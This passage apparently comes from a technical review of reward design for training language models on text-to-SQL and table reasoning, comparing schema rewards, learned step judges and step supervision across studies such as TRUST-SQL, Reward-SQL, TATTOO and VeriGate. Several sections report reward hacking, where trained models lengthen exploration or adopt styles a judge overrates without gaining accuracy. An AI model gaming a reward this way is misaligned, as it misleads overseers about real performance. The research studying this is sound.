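| Exact list: query | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| List with Assists: search and proposal | 0 | −1 | −0.25 |
| List with Assists: query | 0 | −1 | 0 |

With a single total reward, training lowers the probability of a correct query in two of the attempts because an earlier message contained an unnecessary column, and raises the probability of the same query in the other two. Over many attempts, these changes partly cancel, but they add noise to the updates for writing SQL. Normalisation also removes the effect of the 0.25 weight in this group, because the attempts differ only in their schema reward.

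The same magnification was useful with Lei and colleagues' cell rewards because the extra reward there reflected a mistake in the computation behind the answer. Here the mistake is in a separate step, and the query that follows is correct.

With λ at 0.375, the number of turns rose sharply and the model tended to keep exploring instead of writing a query. Jian and colleagues attribute this to too much weight on finding the schema. That cannot be the whole explanation, because R_schema is zero unless the attempt ends with the right result, so a model that never finishes earns nothing from it. But among attempts that do finish, more exploration may produce an exact list more often, and a higher λ increases the reward for one.

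Supervised training on example explorations before reinforcement learning was also important. Without it, the 4-billion-parameter model learned to retrieve every table and column in its first turn, which turned the task back into ordinary text-to-SQL. It scored 59.9%, compared with 64.9% with the supervised training.

#### Paying for the list only when the query works

Jian and colleagues also varied the conditions for earning the schema reward:

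| Schema reward | Accuracy on BIRD | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| For an exact list, whatever the final result | 52.7% | 6.71 |
| For an exact list, if the final result is right | 64.5% | 5.64 |
| Graded by the number of superfluous items, if nothing is missing and the final result is right | 64.0% | 5.03 |

Rewarding a correct schema list even when the query after it failed produced the lowest accuracy and the longest attempts, although it seems fairer to give credit for a correct list. On a question where every query returns a wrong result, all attempts may earn the same outcome reward, leaving only the schema reward to learn from. The model can then increase its reward by searching longer, even if it never learns to write the query. Training allowed at most ten turns, so a longer search also left fewer turns for writing and testing SQL.

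Requiring the right result removes the reward for a good list that doesn't lead to a correct query. The drawback is that an exact list followed by a faulty query gets no schema credit, and A_schema may even make that list less likely. In these experiments, this evidently did much less harm than rewarding exploration for its own sake. Graded and all-or-nothing rewards performed about the same, since the half-point difference between them is well within chance.

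These are the best-controlled comparisons of where a schema reward should go, but Jian and colleagues report only one training run per setting and do not name the model size used for the ablations. Their test with four random seeds varied only how a finished model sampled its answers. Training also became unstable when they raised the limit from 10 turns to 12. The number of turns jumped and accuracy fell sharply. The very low scores of 52.7% and 54.2% may therefore partly reflect unstable training, and the value at which λ becomes too large could differ in another run.

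### Other reward designs

A schema reward in a single total does not always do harm. Dai, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *ReEx-SQL*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to run exploratory queries and read their results before writing the final one. Their reward is a weighted sum of five scores, including one for the share of the gold query's tables and columns that appear in the final query. The model earns that score whether or not the result is right. They removed one score at a time:

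| Reward | Accuracy on BIRD |
|---|---|
| All five scores | 60.9% |
| Without tables and columns | 57.8% |
| Without an exact textual match to the gold query | 58.0% |
| Without exploration | 59.2% |
| Without execution | 54.4% |

In Dai and colleagues' work, the schema score appears to add 3.1 points, although it is combined with the other rewards and given whether or not the result is correct. The outcome may differ from that of *TRUST-SQL* because the score applies to the columns in the final query, so a model cannot earn it by exploring for longer or by writing a good list and then ignoring it. Dai and colleagues also gave the model a filtered schema at the start, which left less to search for.

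| Work | Columns that earn the schema reward | Right result required | Tokens that receive the credit | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pourreza and colleagues | Those in the final query | No | All | +0.3 points |
| Dai and colleagues | Those in the final query | No | All | +3.1 points |
| Jian and colleagues | Those in a separate list | Yes | All | −2.2 points |
| Jian and colleagues | Those in a separate list | Yes | Up to the list | +3.6 points |
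| Jian and colleagues | Those in a separate list | No | Up to the list | −8.2 points |

The pattern is consistent with the idea that a separate step needs stricter rules for earning reward than a choice inside the query. But the three studies used different models, training data and prompts, and each reports one figure per setting. Dai and colleagues also raised accuracy from 60.9% to 63.4% only by reweighting the same five scores, so some of the gains in their table could depend on the initial weights.

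Dai and colleagues rewarded exploration directly without causing the model to explore endlessly. If the final query is wrong, the exploration score is a sigmoid function of the number of turns n:

σ(n) = 1 / (1 + e^(−n))

The exploration score is 0.73 after one turn and 0.95 after three, so further turns can add at most 0.05. A correct final query earns the full score of 1 regardless of how many turns it took, and repeating an exploratory query reduces the score to 0. Quadrupling the score's weight made responses longer but raised accuracy by 1.1 points. Rewarding exploration appears to be much safer when the reward levels off quickly.

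Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-SQL*, rewarded improvement between attempts. Their model writes a query, receives labels for its errors, such as a missing join, and tries again. An automatic comparison with the gold query produces the labels. If F measures similarity to the gold query in structure and wording, the reward for progress depends on

Δ = F(last query) − F(first query)

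A positive Δ earns a reward in proportion to its size, while zero or negative progress brings a fixed penalty. On its own, this scheme would favor a poor first query, because moving from a similarity of 0.2 to 1.0 earns four times as much as moving from 0.8 to 1.0, and a perfect first query shows no progress. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a second reward, which is given for a correct result and shrinks with every turn the model needs. They set the weights so that the highest possible total is generally lower when the first correct query comes later.

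The method adds all of these rewards into one total for the whole series of queries. This is less of a problem than in *TRUST-SQL*, because each turn produces a complete query and the comparison covers the query itself. On three test sets, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the method improved its execution accuracy over the untrained model by an average of 8.5%. This figure includes the effects of ordinary reinforcement learning and several turns of feedback, so it does not show how much rewarding progress helped by itself.

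Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and Fauqueur (2025), in *Sparks of Tabular Reasoning via Text2SQL Reinforcement Learning*, went further from the outcome and never ran the queries. One of their four rewards measures the longest stretch of text shared with the gold query, and another compares the two queries clause by clause. The other two come from a language model, o3-mini, which counts the changes needed to correct a query and also grades its quality. It also judged the final accuracy on BIRD:

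| Rewards | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 4.7% | 9.5% |
| Best single reward (shared text) | 8.2% | 9.1% |
| Best two | 8.6% | 10.8% |
| All four | 8.0% | 15.5% |

Using all four rewards instead of one raised Qwen's score by 6.4 points but left Llama's almost unchanged. Rewarding only shared text did not improve Qwen's score. No run used only an outcome reward, so the experiment cannot show whether partial rewards train a model better than rewarding only a correct result. One model both supplied some of the rewards and judged the test answers, so part of the gain may reflect that model's scoring biases.

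*DualSQL* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of credit by splitting the task between two agents. One selects the tables and columns, and the other receives that selection and writes the query. The agents share model weights, but each has its own attempts, reward and group-relative advantage. As in *TRUST-SQL*, the schema reward never directly affects the tokens of the query.

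Chen and colleagues reward a good selection even if the query later fails. An exact selection earns 1. A selection that contains everything in the gold query plus some extra items earns 0.9, and it loses more only if fewer than 20% of its items are needed. It could therefore be up to five times as long as necessary and still earn 0.9. This leniency is appropriate because the second agent can ignore an extra column but may have trouble without a necessary one.

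The unconditional reward that did so badly in *TRUST-SQL* is thus part of a successful system, *DualSQL*. With 8 billion parameters, *DualSQL* averaged 71.1% on BIRD over eight runs, slightly above the 70.5% of the 32-billion-parameter model by Yao and colleagues. One likely reason for this success is that the first agent cannot use up the second agent's turns by searching for too long. Chen and colleagues also reduce the reward for very long attempts and end any attempt that makes the same tool call twice.

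The high score does not show that the schema reward caused the improvement. Chen and colleagues also trained on 3,755 selected questions after correcting 384 annotation errors, and gave both agents one tool for searching cell values and another with prepared descriptions of the database. Their outcome reward was also stricter than the usual comparison on BIRD because it counted duplicate rows, so it could detect an unnecessary join that returned the same row twice.

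### Errors that a list of columns cannot correct

Even perfect choices of tables and columns would leave many queries wrong. In the experiment by Pourreza and colleagues, supplying exactly the right ones raised the accuracy of the model trained on results alone only from 62.32% to 68.90%. Jian and colleagues classified 144 failures of their trained 8-billion-parameter model. Wrong tables or columns caused 30.6% of them, and logic errors, such as a wrong filter or aggregation, caused 66.7%.

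The gold query also contains the correct filters and aggregations, but these are harder to turn into fair labels. `Goals > 3` and `Goals >= 4` select the same players when goals are whole numbers, but comparing the text would mark one of them wrong. *Reward-SQL* (2025) instead trains a model to score the steps of a query as the query is built.

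## Step scores from a learned judge

A comparison with reference columns or cells is exact. In *MERIT*, for example, Jiang and colleagues reward a model for the cells it cites as evidence, and a cell counts only if its row, column and value all match a reference cell. But this check needs reference cells for every training question and can't score steps that have no reference, such as a sentence explaining why two numbers should be added.

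A process reward model can score such steps. It is a trained judge, usually a language model, that reads the question, the table and the reasoning so far and scores each step. Once trained, it needs no reference answer, so it also works on new questions, but its scores can be wrong.

Developers use step scores for selection and for training. In selection (best-of-N), a trained model makes several attempts at a question and the judge picks the one with the highest score. In training, the scores become part of the reward. A judge that is useful for selection can still be harmful in training, because training can teach the model to produce whatever the judge overrates.

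### How well judges check table steps

In *TATTOO*, Zou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a 72-billion-parameter judge built for mathematics. They took 500 responses in which a reasoning model had selected part of a table, replaced each selection with a random part of the same table, and had the judge score both versions. The two sets of scores were nearly identical. Some of the original selections were presumably wrong too, but a judge that could check them against the question should still have scored them higher on average. In one case, the question asked for the average prominence of certain mountains, but the model used the columns for country and elevation, and the judge still marked the step correct.

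Zou and colleagues also had this judge pick the best of 32 attempts at each question, then asked experts to classify 500 of the wrong answers it had picked. In 47.7% of them, the model had failed to retrieve the right part of the table, and in 34.3% it had misused the cells it retrieved, for example by counting some of them twice. Only 12.0% came from errors in reasoning that did not involve the table. These shares don't measure how often the judge misses each kind of error. Retrieval errors may be more common among the attempts, and for some questions all 32 attempts may have been wrong.

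Misused cells are hard to detect partly because the model may have copied them out many sentences before using them. According to Zou and colleagues, judges focus on the current step and miss its dependence on distant ones. Selection improved when the researchers repeated the retrieved cells directly before each step that used them.

Judges trained on table questions do better. In *Exploring Generative Process Reward Modeling for Semi-Structured Data*, Tang, Zhou and Mesgar (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on WikiTableQuestions and TabFact, a set of claims about Wikipedia tables. The judge checks each step in words, then checks it again by writing and running a short Python program. They measured its accuracy on hand-labelled steps from these two datasets and from two that were not in its training data, CRT (complex questions) and SciTab (claims about scientific tables).

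| Judge | WikiTableQuestions | TabFact | CRT | SciTab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 7B judge, words only | 81.0% | 80.3% | 71.6% | 75.0% |
| Trained 7B judge, words and code | 91.4% | 90.1% | 77.6% | 84.9% |
| General 32B language model | 90.3% | 88.6% | 81.6% | 84.8% |

Of the 1,916 labelled steps, 1,366 were correct, so a judge that approved every step would have been right 71% of the time. This makes the words-only scores less impressive. Tang and colleagues also examined 60 steps on which the verdicts with and without code disagreed, and the verdict with code was right for 43. Code improved verdicts that involved counting, adding or looking up particular cells, but made them worse when the program printed most of the table instead of the relevant cells, or when it counted the header as a row and read the wrong line.

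### Where the judge's labels come from

Zou and colleagues built an 8-billion-parameter judge, also called TATTOO, to address these weaknesses. They collected solutions from stronger models and sorted the steps into three kinds: retrieving part of the table, using the retrieved cells, and reasoning without the table. A language model labelled each step correct (1) or incorrect (−1) and wrote an explanation for the label. For steps that used retrieved cells, they inserted the correct part of the table before the explanation.

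They then replaced the lookups and calculations in the explanations with calls to tools and the tools' real outputs. For instance, the judge learns to check a step that adds Ana's and Ben's goals by running a line of code that reads the two cells and adds them. The tools make the explanations more accurate, but the labels still come from a language model. The finished judge gives a table reward for the first two kinds of step and a reasoning reward for the third. An attempt's score is the average over its steps.

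TATTOO first learned to imitate about 60,000 of these explanations. Reinforcement learning followed, in which the judge itself earned a reward for every step it checked:

s = 1[verdict matches the label] + λ_cal · ln p(label) + λ_tool · 1[explanation uses a tool's output correctly]

Here p(label) is the probability the judge assigns to the labelled verdict, so the middle term penalises the judge for low confidence in the right verdict or high confidence in the wrong one. The main version used 0.8 for λ_cal and 1.0 for λ_tool.

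Labels can also come from final results. In *Reward-SQL*, the model writes a query as a chain of short named subqueries and runs each one before it writes the next. The label for a step is the share of continuations from that step that reach the right result. If six of eight continuations succeed after the model has selected the rows for Ana and Ben, that step gets a label of 0.75. The search that produced these labels took about 18 hours for some 16,000 training examples.

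A third method is to damage good reasoning on purpose. In *CAPER*, Ban, Shi and colleagues (2026) changed one part of a correct query and trained their judge to prefer the original clause. For failed queries, they found the first clause that differed from the gold query and treated the gold version as better. This rule can mark a harmless difference as the error when the real mistake comes later.

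Labels based on results miss some of the same errors that outcome rewards miss. On the Ana and Ben question, a subquery that selects their assists leads to 7 as reliably as one that selects their goals, so *Reward-SQL* would give both steps a high label. Ban and colleagues keep a damaged query only if its result changes, so they would discard the version that sums assists. A judge can still learn from other questions that "goals" refers to the Goals column and apply that here. However, it cannot learn from such labels to reject an error that never changes a result, such as a redundant join.

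Kwok and colleagues found that people and language models agree more about which cells are relevant than about which steps are correct. They therefore have a separate model plan which cells each step needs, and the score measures how much of the reasoning model's attention falls on those cells. This is easier than judging whether a whole step is correct, but the score rewards attention to the wrong cells if the plan names them.

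### Choosing among finished attempts

Zou and colleagues tested their judge mainly by selection. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model made 32 attempts at each question, and each method picked one.

| Method | Numerical reasoning | Fact checking | Data analysis | WikiTableQuestions | MMQA (several tables) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 66.5% | 77.4% | 26.1% | 67.0% | 20.1% | 51.4% |
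| General language model as judge | 66.9% | 78.6% | 28.4% | 68.1% | 22.7% | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 75.3% | 79.8% | 32.4% | 72.6% | 28.6% | 57.7% |
| TATTOO (8B) | 78.1% | 82.0% | 34.3% | 74.9% | 30.5% | 60.0% |

TATTOO beat a judge nine times its size by 2.2 points on average. The mathematics judge also did well, although it barely distinguished relevant parts of a table from random ones. Much of the benefit of selection therefore probably comes from catching other mistakes. The paper's main reported gain, a 30.9% improvement in the reasoning model, comes entirely from choices made at inference. Zou and colleagues also derive a theorem about updating a model with their step rewards, but they did not train the reasoning model that way.

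In the ablations, training the judge with reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 56.5% to 62.3%, averaged over three tasks and four attempt counts. The paper reports this 5.8-point gain as a relative gain of 10.2%. Before this training, TATTOO picked the right answer for 75.2% of fact-checking questions with 32 attempts, fewer than a simple vote did. Removing the reward for using tools lowered accuracy by an average of 4.4 points across the three tasks at 32 attempts, and removing the calibration term lowered it by 1.5. No ablation merged the table and reasoning rewards, so the benefit of separating them is unknown.

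A judge that scores steps more accurately does not always choose answers better. The 7-billion-parameter judge that Tang and colleagues trained scored steps more accurately than the general 32-billion-parameter model on three of the four datasets, but it chose answers less well on the two familiar ones. On the unfamiliar datasets, it did slightly worse than a majority vote (53% against 56% on CRT and 60% against 62% on SciTab).

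Tang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to averaging. Suppose one attempt at the Ana and Ben question has three steps, each scored 0.8, and reaches the answer 7. Another has eight harmless remarks, each scored 0.95, and one step, scored 0.1, that uses Ben's assists instead of his goals. It reaches the answer 5. The second attempt averages higher, 0.86 against 0.80.

Multiplying the scores would give 0.51 for the first attempt and 0.07 for the second. But a product penalises length, since 14 good steps with scores of 0.95 multiply to only 0.49. It also rejects an attempt for a mistake that has no effect on the answer, and such mistakes are common in table questions because later steps often don't depend on earlier ones. Giving more weight to the final steps raised the accuracy of a larger judge's choices by 1.1 to 4.6 points across the four datasets.

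In *Reward-SQL*, selecting among attempts by step scores was more accurate than two simpler methods. With eight attempts per question on BIRD, choosing the most common result gave 66.6% accuracy, a model that scored only the complete query gave 67.1%, and the step judge gave 68.7%. With 32 attempts, the step judge's choice was right for 70.3% of questions, although at least one attempt was right for 76.1%. But producing and scoring 32 attempts took about 12 seconds per question, compared with 0.8 seconds for a single query.

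### Step scores as a training reward

*Reward-SQL* also uses its judge in training. The tokens of step i receive

R_i = R_out + Σ m_k, over all steps k from i to the last

R_out is 1 if the result is correct and 0 otherwise, and m_k is a weighted average of the judge's scores up to step k. The weights increase with the model's confidence in its tokens. The researchers added the weights because the judge sometimes gave high scores to subqueries that ran correctly but did nothing useful. The weights probably have little effect, since they averaged 0.47 for chains with redundant steps and 0.50 for the others.

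| Training | Accuracy on BIRD, one query | Best of eight, chosen by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 63.2% | 67.4% |
| Plus reinforcement learning on results | 62.6% | 67.0% |
| Plus reinforcement learning on results and steps | 66.0% | 68.7% |

Reinforcement learning with step scores was 3.4 points more accurate than reinforcement learning on final results alone, but only 2.8 points more accurate than supervised training. The gains differ because rewarding only final results slightly lowered accuracy. Without reinforcement learning, using the judge to choose among eight attempts added 4.2 points. When the judge chose the answer, training with its scores added only 1.7 points over training on results alone.

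In a separate comparison of the same two rewards, the final scores were 61.8% with step scores and 59.6% without. The outcome-only run declined late in training, and the gap between the runs' average scores after the first 50 steps was a smaller 1.3 points.

The outcome-only baseline may also be weak. Yao and colleagues reached 68.9% on BIRD with a 7-billion-parameter model and a simple outcome reward, so step scores might add less to a better-tuned baseline.

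Ban and colleagues use the judge to score each clause of a query. The last clause also gets a reward if the result is right, and the tokens in a clause are trained only on the rewards that follow them. On failed queries it had not seen, their 9-billion-parameter judge ranked the faulty clause first 84.5% of the time. The paper reports a relative improvement of up to 15.3% over GPT-5.4, but a comparison with a different model does not isolate the effect of the clause scores.

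#### A reward that depends on both the answer and the steps

*V-tableR1* (Jiang, An and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to answer questions about images of tables. The model learns to write down the row, column and value of each cell it reads before it calculates anything. On a question about an American football player's total rushing yards, the untrained model gave 4,911, which was the total from the receiving section. The trained model cited row 14, column 4 and gave the correct total, 8,189.

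A 32-billion-parameter judge, which they call a critic, scores the whole chain from 0 to 1. It learned from sound chains and from copies in which another model had changed some coordinates and values, with a lower target score for more serious damage. The reward combines the critic's score c with a format score f and 1 point for a correct answer:

- f + 1 + α, if the answer is right and c is above a high threshold
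- f + 1 + α·c, if the answer is right and c is between the two thresholds
- f + β, if the answer is right but c is below the low threshold
- f, if the answer is wrong

Suppose f = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, and the model makes four attempts at the Ana and Ben question. Two reach the correct answer, one by summing goals, which the critic approves, and one by summing assists, which it rejects. The other two give wrong answers. The rewards are 2.5, 1.2, 1 and 1, which become advantages of +1.72, −0.36, −0.68 and −0.68. Training therefore discourages the sum of assists, which would have an advantage of +1 under an outcome reward alone. If the critic wrongly gives the sum of assists a high score too, training reinforces both sums.

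Jiang and colleagues compared several training algorithms on a 2-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Fact checking | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 81.34% | 46.43% |
| Their algorithm without the critic | 83.12% | 49.34% |
| Their algorithm with the critic | 86.12% | 51.04% |

Adding the critic to the paper's algorithm raised scores by 3.00 and 1.70 points, which is the fair measure of step supervision. The paper emphasises its larger gains over GRPO, 4.78 and 4.61 points, but these also reflect other changes to the algorithm, such as training only on attempts of certain lengths. On question answering, those other changes account for most of the gain. Some of the critic's contribution may also come from its size, because a model 16 times as large as the one being trained can pass on knowledge as well as check steps.

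GPT-5 rated the trained model's reasoning higher than the original model's. On a scale of 1 to 5, the score for locating cells rose from 2.3 to 3.8, and the score for correct intermediate steps rose from 2.8 to 3.4. However, the original model had received none of the additional training, including the supervised stage that taught the trained model to write coordinates. The ratings therefore do not isolate the effect of step supervision.

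### Learning to please the judge

A judge's random errors partly cancel out over many questions, but a consistent preference does not. Suppose a judge slightly prefers answers with numbered steps. If four wrong attempts get scores of 0.42, 0.42, 0.40 and 0.40, and the first two have numbered steps, GRPO turns the scores into advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The model learns to number its steps, and its scores rise without a gain in accuracy. When the judge is used only to select among existing attempts, the preference can only affect which one is chosen.

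In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained a model on mathematics, using the product of its step scores as the reward. The judge's score rose quickly, but the share of correct answers barely changed. Wrong responses with high scores tended to be longer, with more steps and certain recurring stylistic and structural words.

Their method uses the judge's scores only when every answer in a group of attempts is wrong, because GRPO provides no training signal in that case. If the group contains both right and wrong answers, training uses ordinary GRPO. Groups with no right answer are common on hard questions. With a 5% chance of success per attempt, all eight attempts fail 66% of the time.

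When the judge is on, each step receives the sum of its own score and all later scores in the attempt:

c_j = r_j + r_(j+1) + … + r_S

Here r_j is the score of step j and S is the number of steps. Training normalises these sums within the group, as GRPO does with rewards, so a step gains probability only if what follows it scores higher than is usual for the group. The table below gives the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on six mathematics tests.

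| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 24.8% |
| Judge only, product of step scores | 10.0% |
| Judge only, separate credit for each step | 21.7% |
| Product of step scores, only when every answer is wrong | 26.7% |
| Separate credit for each step, only when every answer is wrong | 27.8% |

Training on the judge's scores alone did worse than training without the judge. Using the judge only for groups with no right answer made the largest difference, and crediting each step separately then added about one point. About 70% of the 3.0-point gain over ordinary GRPO came from one test, AMC. For a 7-billion-parameter model, training on the product of the scores lowered average accuracy by only about 1.0 points, and the full method raised it by 1.6. That run updated only a small set of added weights, which may have limited how much the model could adapt to the judge.

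Agrawal and colleagues prove that their method is unaffected if a change in the model's style shifts all the sums c_j for a question by the same amount or multiplies them by the same positive factor. But a style that adds the same amount to every step score doesn't shift all the sums equally. If it adds 0.1 per step, the first step's sum rises by 0.3 in a three-step attempt and by 1.0 in a ten-step attempt, so a model could still gain by writing more steps.

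On prompts where ordinary training had found no right answers, the model trained on the product had an average score of 0.51 from the judge used in training but 0.03 from a different judge. The model trained with *VeriGate* scored 0.20 and 0.14, which suggests that it adapted less to one judge. Neither model solved more than 2% of these problems, so the better scores had not yet led to more right answers.

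The systems described here differ in when the judge can affect the reward.

| System | When the judge's score counts | Can a wrong answer earn more than a right one? |
|---|---|---|
| *Reward-SQL* | Always | Yes |
| *CAPER* | Always | Yes |
| *V-tableR1* | When the answer is right | Not if both have the same format score |
| *VeriGate* | When every answer in the group is wrong | No |

In *Reward-SQL*, for example, a wrong query with four steps and an average step score of 0.8 earns 3.2 for its first step, while a right query with two steps and an average of 0.9 earns 2.8. The paper still reports stable training, so the judge may have scored most wrong chains low enough to keep them from earning more than right ones. But the risk is real, as Jian and colleagues found when they rewarded a correct list of columns whether or not the query worked.

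The conditions in *V-tableR1* and *VeriGate* solve different problems. *V-tableR1* can discourage the sum of assists, but its critic doesn't help on questions the model always gets wrong. *VeriGate* helps with those questions but never corrects a right answer reached by wrong steps. It also relies on the judge for the hardest questions, where Agrawal and colleagues found the scores least reliable. On their most difficult dataset, many correct solutions received low scores.

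## Whether supervised steps make an answer more trustworthy

Accuracy is only one reason to supervise the steps behind an answer. A system that shows which cells it used may also give people better grounds to trust a particular answer. Whether it does depends on four claims:

- Its answers are right more often.
- Its steps are right more often.
- The steps it shows are the ones that produced its answer, which makes them faithful.
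- A reader can use the steps to catch wrong answers.

Each claim can be true even if the next is false. A system that answers the question about Ana's and Ben's goals by adding up their assists gets the right answer by the wrong steps. A network that marks cells as a side output could correctly mark 3 and 4 while its answer layer copies Cleo's 7, so the marked cells would play no part in the answer. A system could show the exact query it ran, but a reader who doesn't know SQL would not notice if the query summed the wrong column.

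### Right answers and right steps in school mathematics

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of training for written reasoning in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems with whole-number answers. In the answer-only version, the model had five worked examples in its prompt, wrote 96 solutions to each problem and trained on those that reached the right answer. In the step-supervised version, it learned to imitate complete human solutions.

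They also trained two models to judge solutions and help choose among 96 of them at test time. One learned only from whether each solution reached the right answer. The other also learned from human annotators, who marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions.

For each system, annotators checked 200 solutions that had the right final answer. The last column below gives the share that contained at least one wrong step.

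| Training | How the final solution was chosen | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on answers | Judge trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Judge trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
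| Imitation of human solutions | Judge trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on the answer judge's scores | Judge trained on answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on the step judge's scores | Judge trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Without a judge, the two kinds of training produced wrong-answer rates only 1.2 percentage points apart, but answer-only training led to far more wrong steps. Together, these error rates imply that the answer-only model got the answer and every step right on about 61% of problems, compared with about 69% for the imitating model.

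The step error rates depend heavily on how strictly the annotators judged. Counting only the errors that both annotators marked gives 7.9% for the answer-only model and 4.8% for the imitating model, while counting every error that either marked gives 31.7% and 18.0%. Some of the errors were harmless. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The answer-only model correctly calculated that he uses 6 masks a day and 12 in two days, but wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

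In the mathematics study by Uesato and colleagues, the judge trained only on final answers reduced wrong steps almost as much as the judge trained on steps. Its verdicts on individual steps matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the answer-based labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a wrong step was easier to learn than working out the answer. They warn that this may not happen in other fields, because a wrong step in mathematics seldom leads to a right answer. Wrong steps often lead to right answers in reasoning over tables, because many queries can return the same answer.

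Better steps may also help a system decide when not to answer. When the imitating model declined to answer the 30% of problems where its chosen solutions had the lowest judge scores, its error rate on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%, about a fifth of the original rate. Declining the same share cut the answer-only model's error rate only to about a third of its original level. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a judge can rely more on the steps when fewer of them are wrong, but they did not test this explanation.

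The following year, another group collected 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to MATH, a harder set of problems. Their step-supervised model solved 78% of the problems in a representative part of the test set. That figure is the share of final answers that were correct, so it supports the claim about right answers more directly than the claim about right steps.

There is evidence that labeling intermediate steps improves those steps when models reason over tables. Operand labels more than doubled Neural Operator's operand accuracy, and Cheng and colleagues' partial labels lowered the share of right answers that came from wrong programs.

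### Two results from 2026

A recent experiment with a much smaller model found almost the opposite of the 2022 results. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, used GRPO to train a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with five mixtures of an outcome reward and a step reward. The outcome reward was 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise. The step reward was the share of the model's steps whose results matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

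The evaluation measured answer accuracy on 1,319 problems and reasoning quality on 45 of them. A solution counted as valid if its reasoning had no contradictions or unsupported jumps.

| Reward | Right answers | Valid reasoning | Steps that matched the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.75% | 40% | 77% |
| 90% answer, 10% steps | 49.30% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Half and half | 57.40% | Not reported | Not reported |
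| 10% answer, 90% steps | 61.10% | 60% | 84% |
| Steps only | 63.73% | 22% | 64% |

The step reward alone gave the best answers but the worst reasoning. According to the paper's abstract, the step reward improved the validity of the steps, but in the results it produced 10 valid solutions out of 45, compared with 18 for the answer reward. GPT-4o, which classified the errors, often found contradictions in the long solutions that the step reward produced. This reward checks each number separately, so a model can earn it with calculations that don't follow from one another.

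The model trained only on the step reward had the lowest share of matching steps, which is harder to explain because it was trained to increase that share. The 45 problems may be part of the reason, since a third of them need six or more steps, compared with 11% of the full test set. Each reward also had only one training run, so another run could change the order. The answer accuracies are based on far more problems than the ratings of the reasoning, and the annotators in the 2022 study checked more solutions per model. Together, the two studies suggest that the form of step supervision matters as much as whether it is used. Imitating whole human solutions improved the steps, while rewarding only matching numbers apparently did not.

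Training on outcomes can also teach a model to find wrong steps. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained a judge that reads a solution, writes out its checks, labels every step and then gives a verdict on the final answer. The judge's reward is 1 if that verdict is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels. They tested it on ProcessBench, where a judge must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or recognise that there isn't one.

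| Judge | Labels used to train it as a judge | Score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | None | 63.8 |
| The same model after training | 3,200 solutions marked right or wrong | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | None | 60.3 |
| The same model after training | 3,200 solutions marked right or wrong | 85.2 |
| A 7B judge | Human step labels | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Step labels estimated by sampling and by a larger model | 78.3 |

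The gains of 13.9 and 24.9 points are the fairest measure because each compares a model with itself. The other two judges started from different models and used different training data.

Fan and colleagues explain the gain with an inequality from information theory:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information, in bits, that the judge's written checks, Z, add about which steps are right, Y. R is the model's internal representation of the solution before it writes anything. On the right, H(D | R) is the uncertainty about whether the answer is right, D, given only R. P_e is the judge's error rate on answers, and H_b(P_e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with that probability. The last term is the uncertainty about D that remains when all the step labels are known. If a judge is usually right about answers, cannot tell from R alone whether an answer is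 right, and the step labels determine whether it is, then the judge's written checks must contain information about which steps are right.

The last term is why this might work less well for tables. Suppose that R reveals nothing, the judge is wrong about 10% of answers, and half of the solutions contain a wrong step. If a wrong step always leads to a wrong answer, the bound is 1 − 0.47 − 0 = 0.53 bits. If 30% of the faulty solutions still reach the right answer, the bound drops to 0.93 − 0.47 − 0.44 = 0.02 bits. Then 23% of right answers come from faulty solutions, about the rate Cheng and colleagues measured for one of their answer-only program generators on HiTab. The judge might still learn to check steps, but the inequality would no longer guarantee it.

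Fan and colleagues expected smaller gains on tasks where the steps determine the outcome less directly. On records of AI agents using tools, training helped three judges find the first error more often, with average gains of 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points. However, one judge did 3.2 points worse on one of the four benchmarks.

### Whether the steps shown produced the answer

Steps can be correct without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. Uesato and colleagues caution that most of a language model's reasoning happens inside the network, so the written steps may not represent it. They make an exception for strictly modular systems.

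Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested whether a modular design is enough to make each part of a network do its intended job. A neural module network runs a program in which each operation is a small trained network called a module. To check the statement "All the dogs are black" against a picture, one module finds the dogs, another keeps the black ones, and others count both sets and compare the counts. When training uses only the final answers, the modules can divide this work in unintended ways. In one example, the network correctly judged the statement false even though the module for finding dogs had missed one. The network had merged finding the dogs with picking out the black ones.

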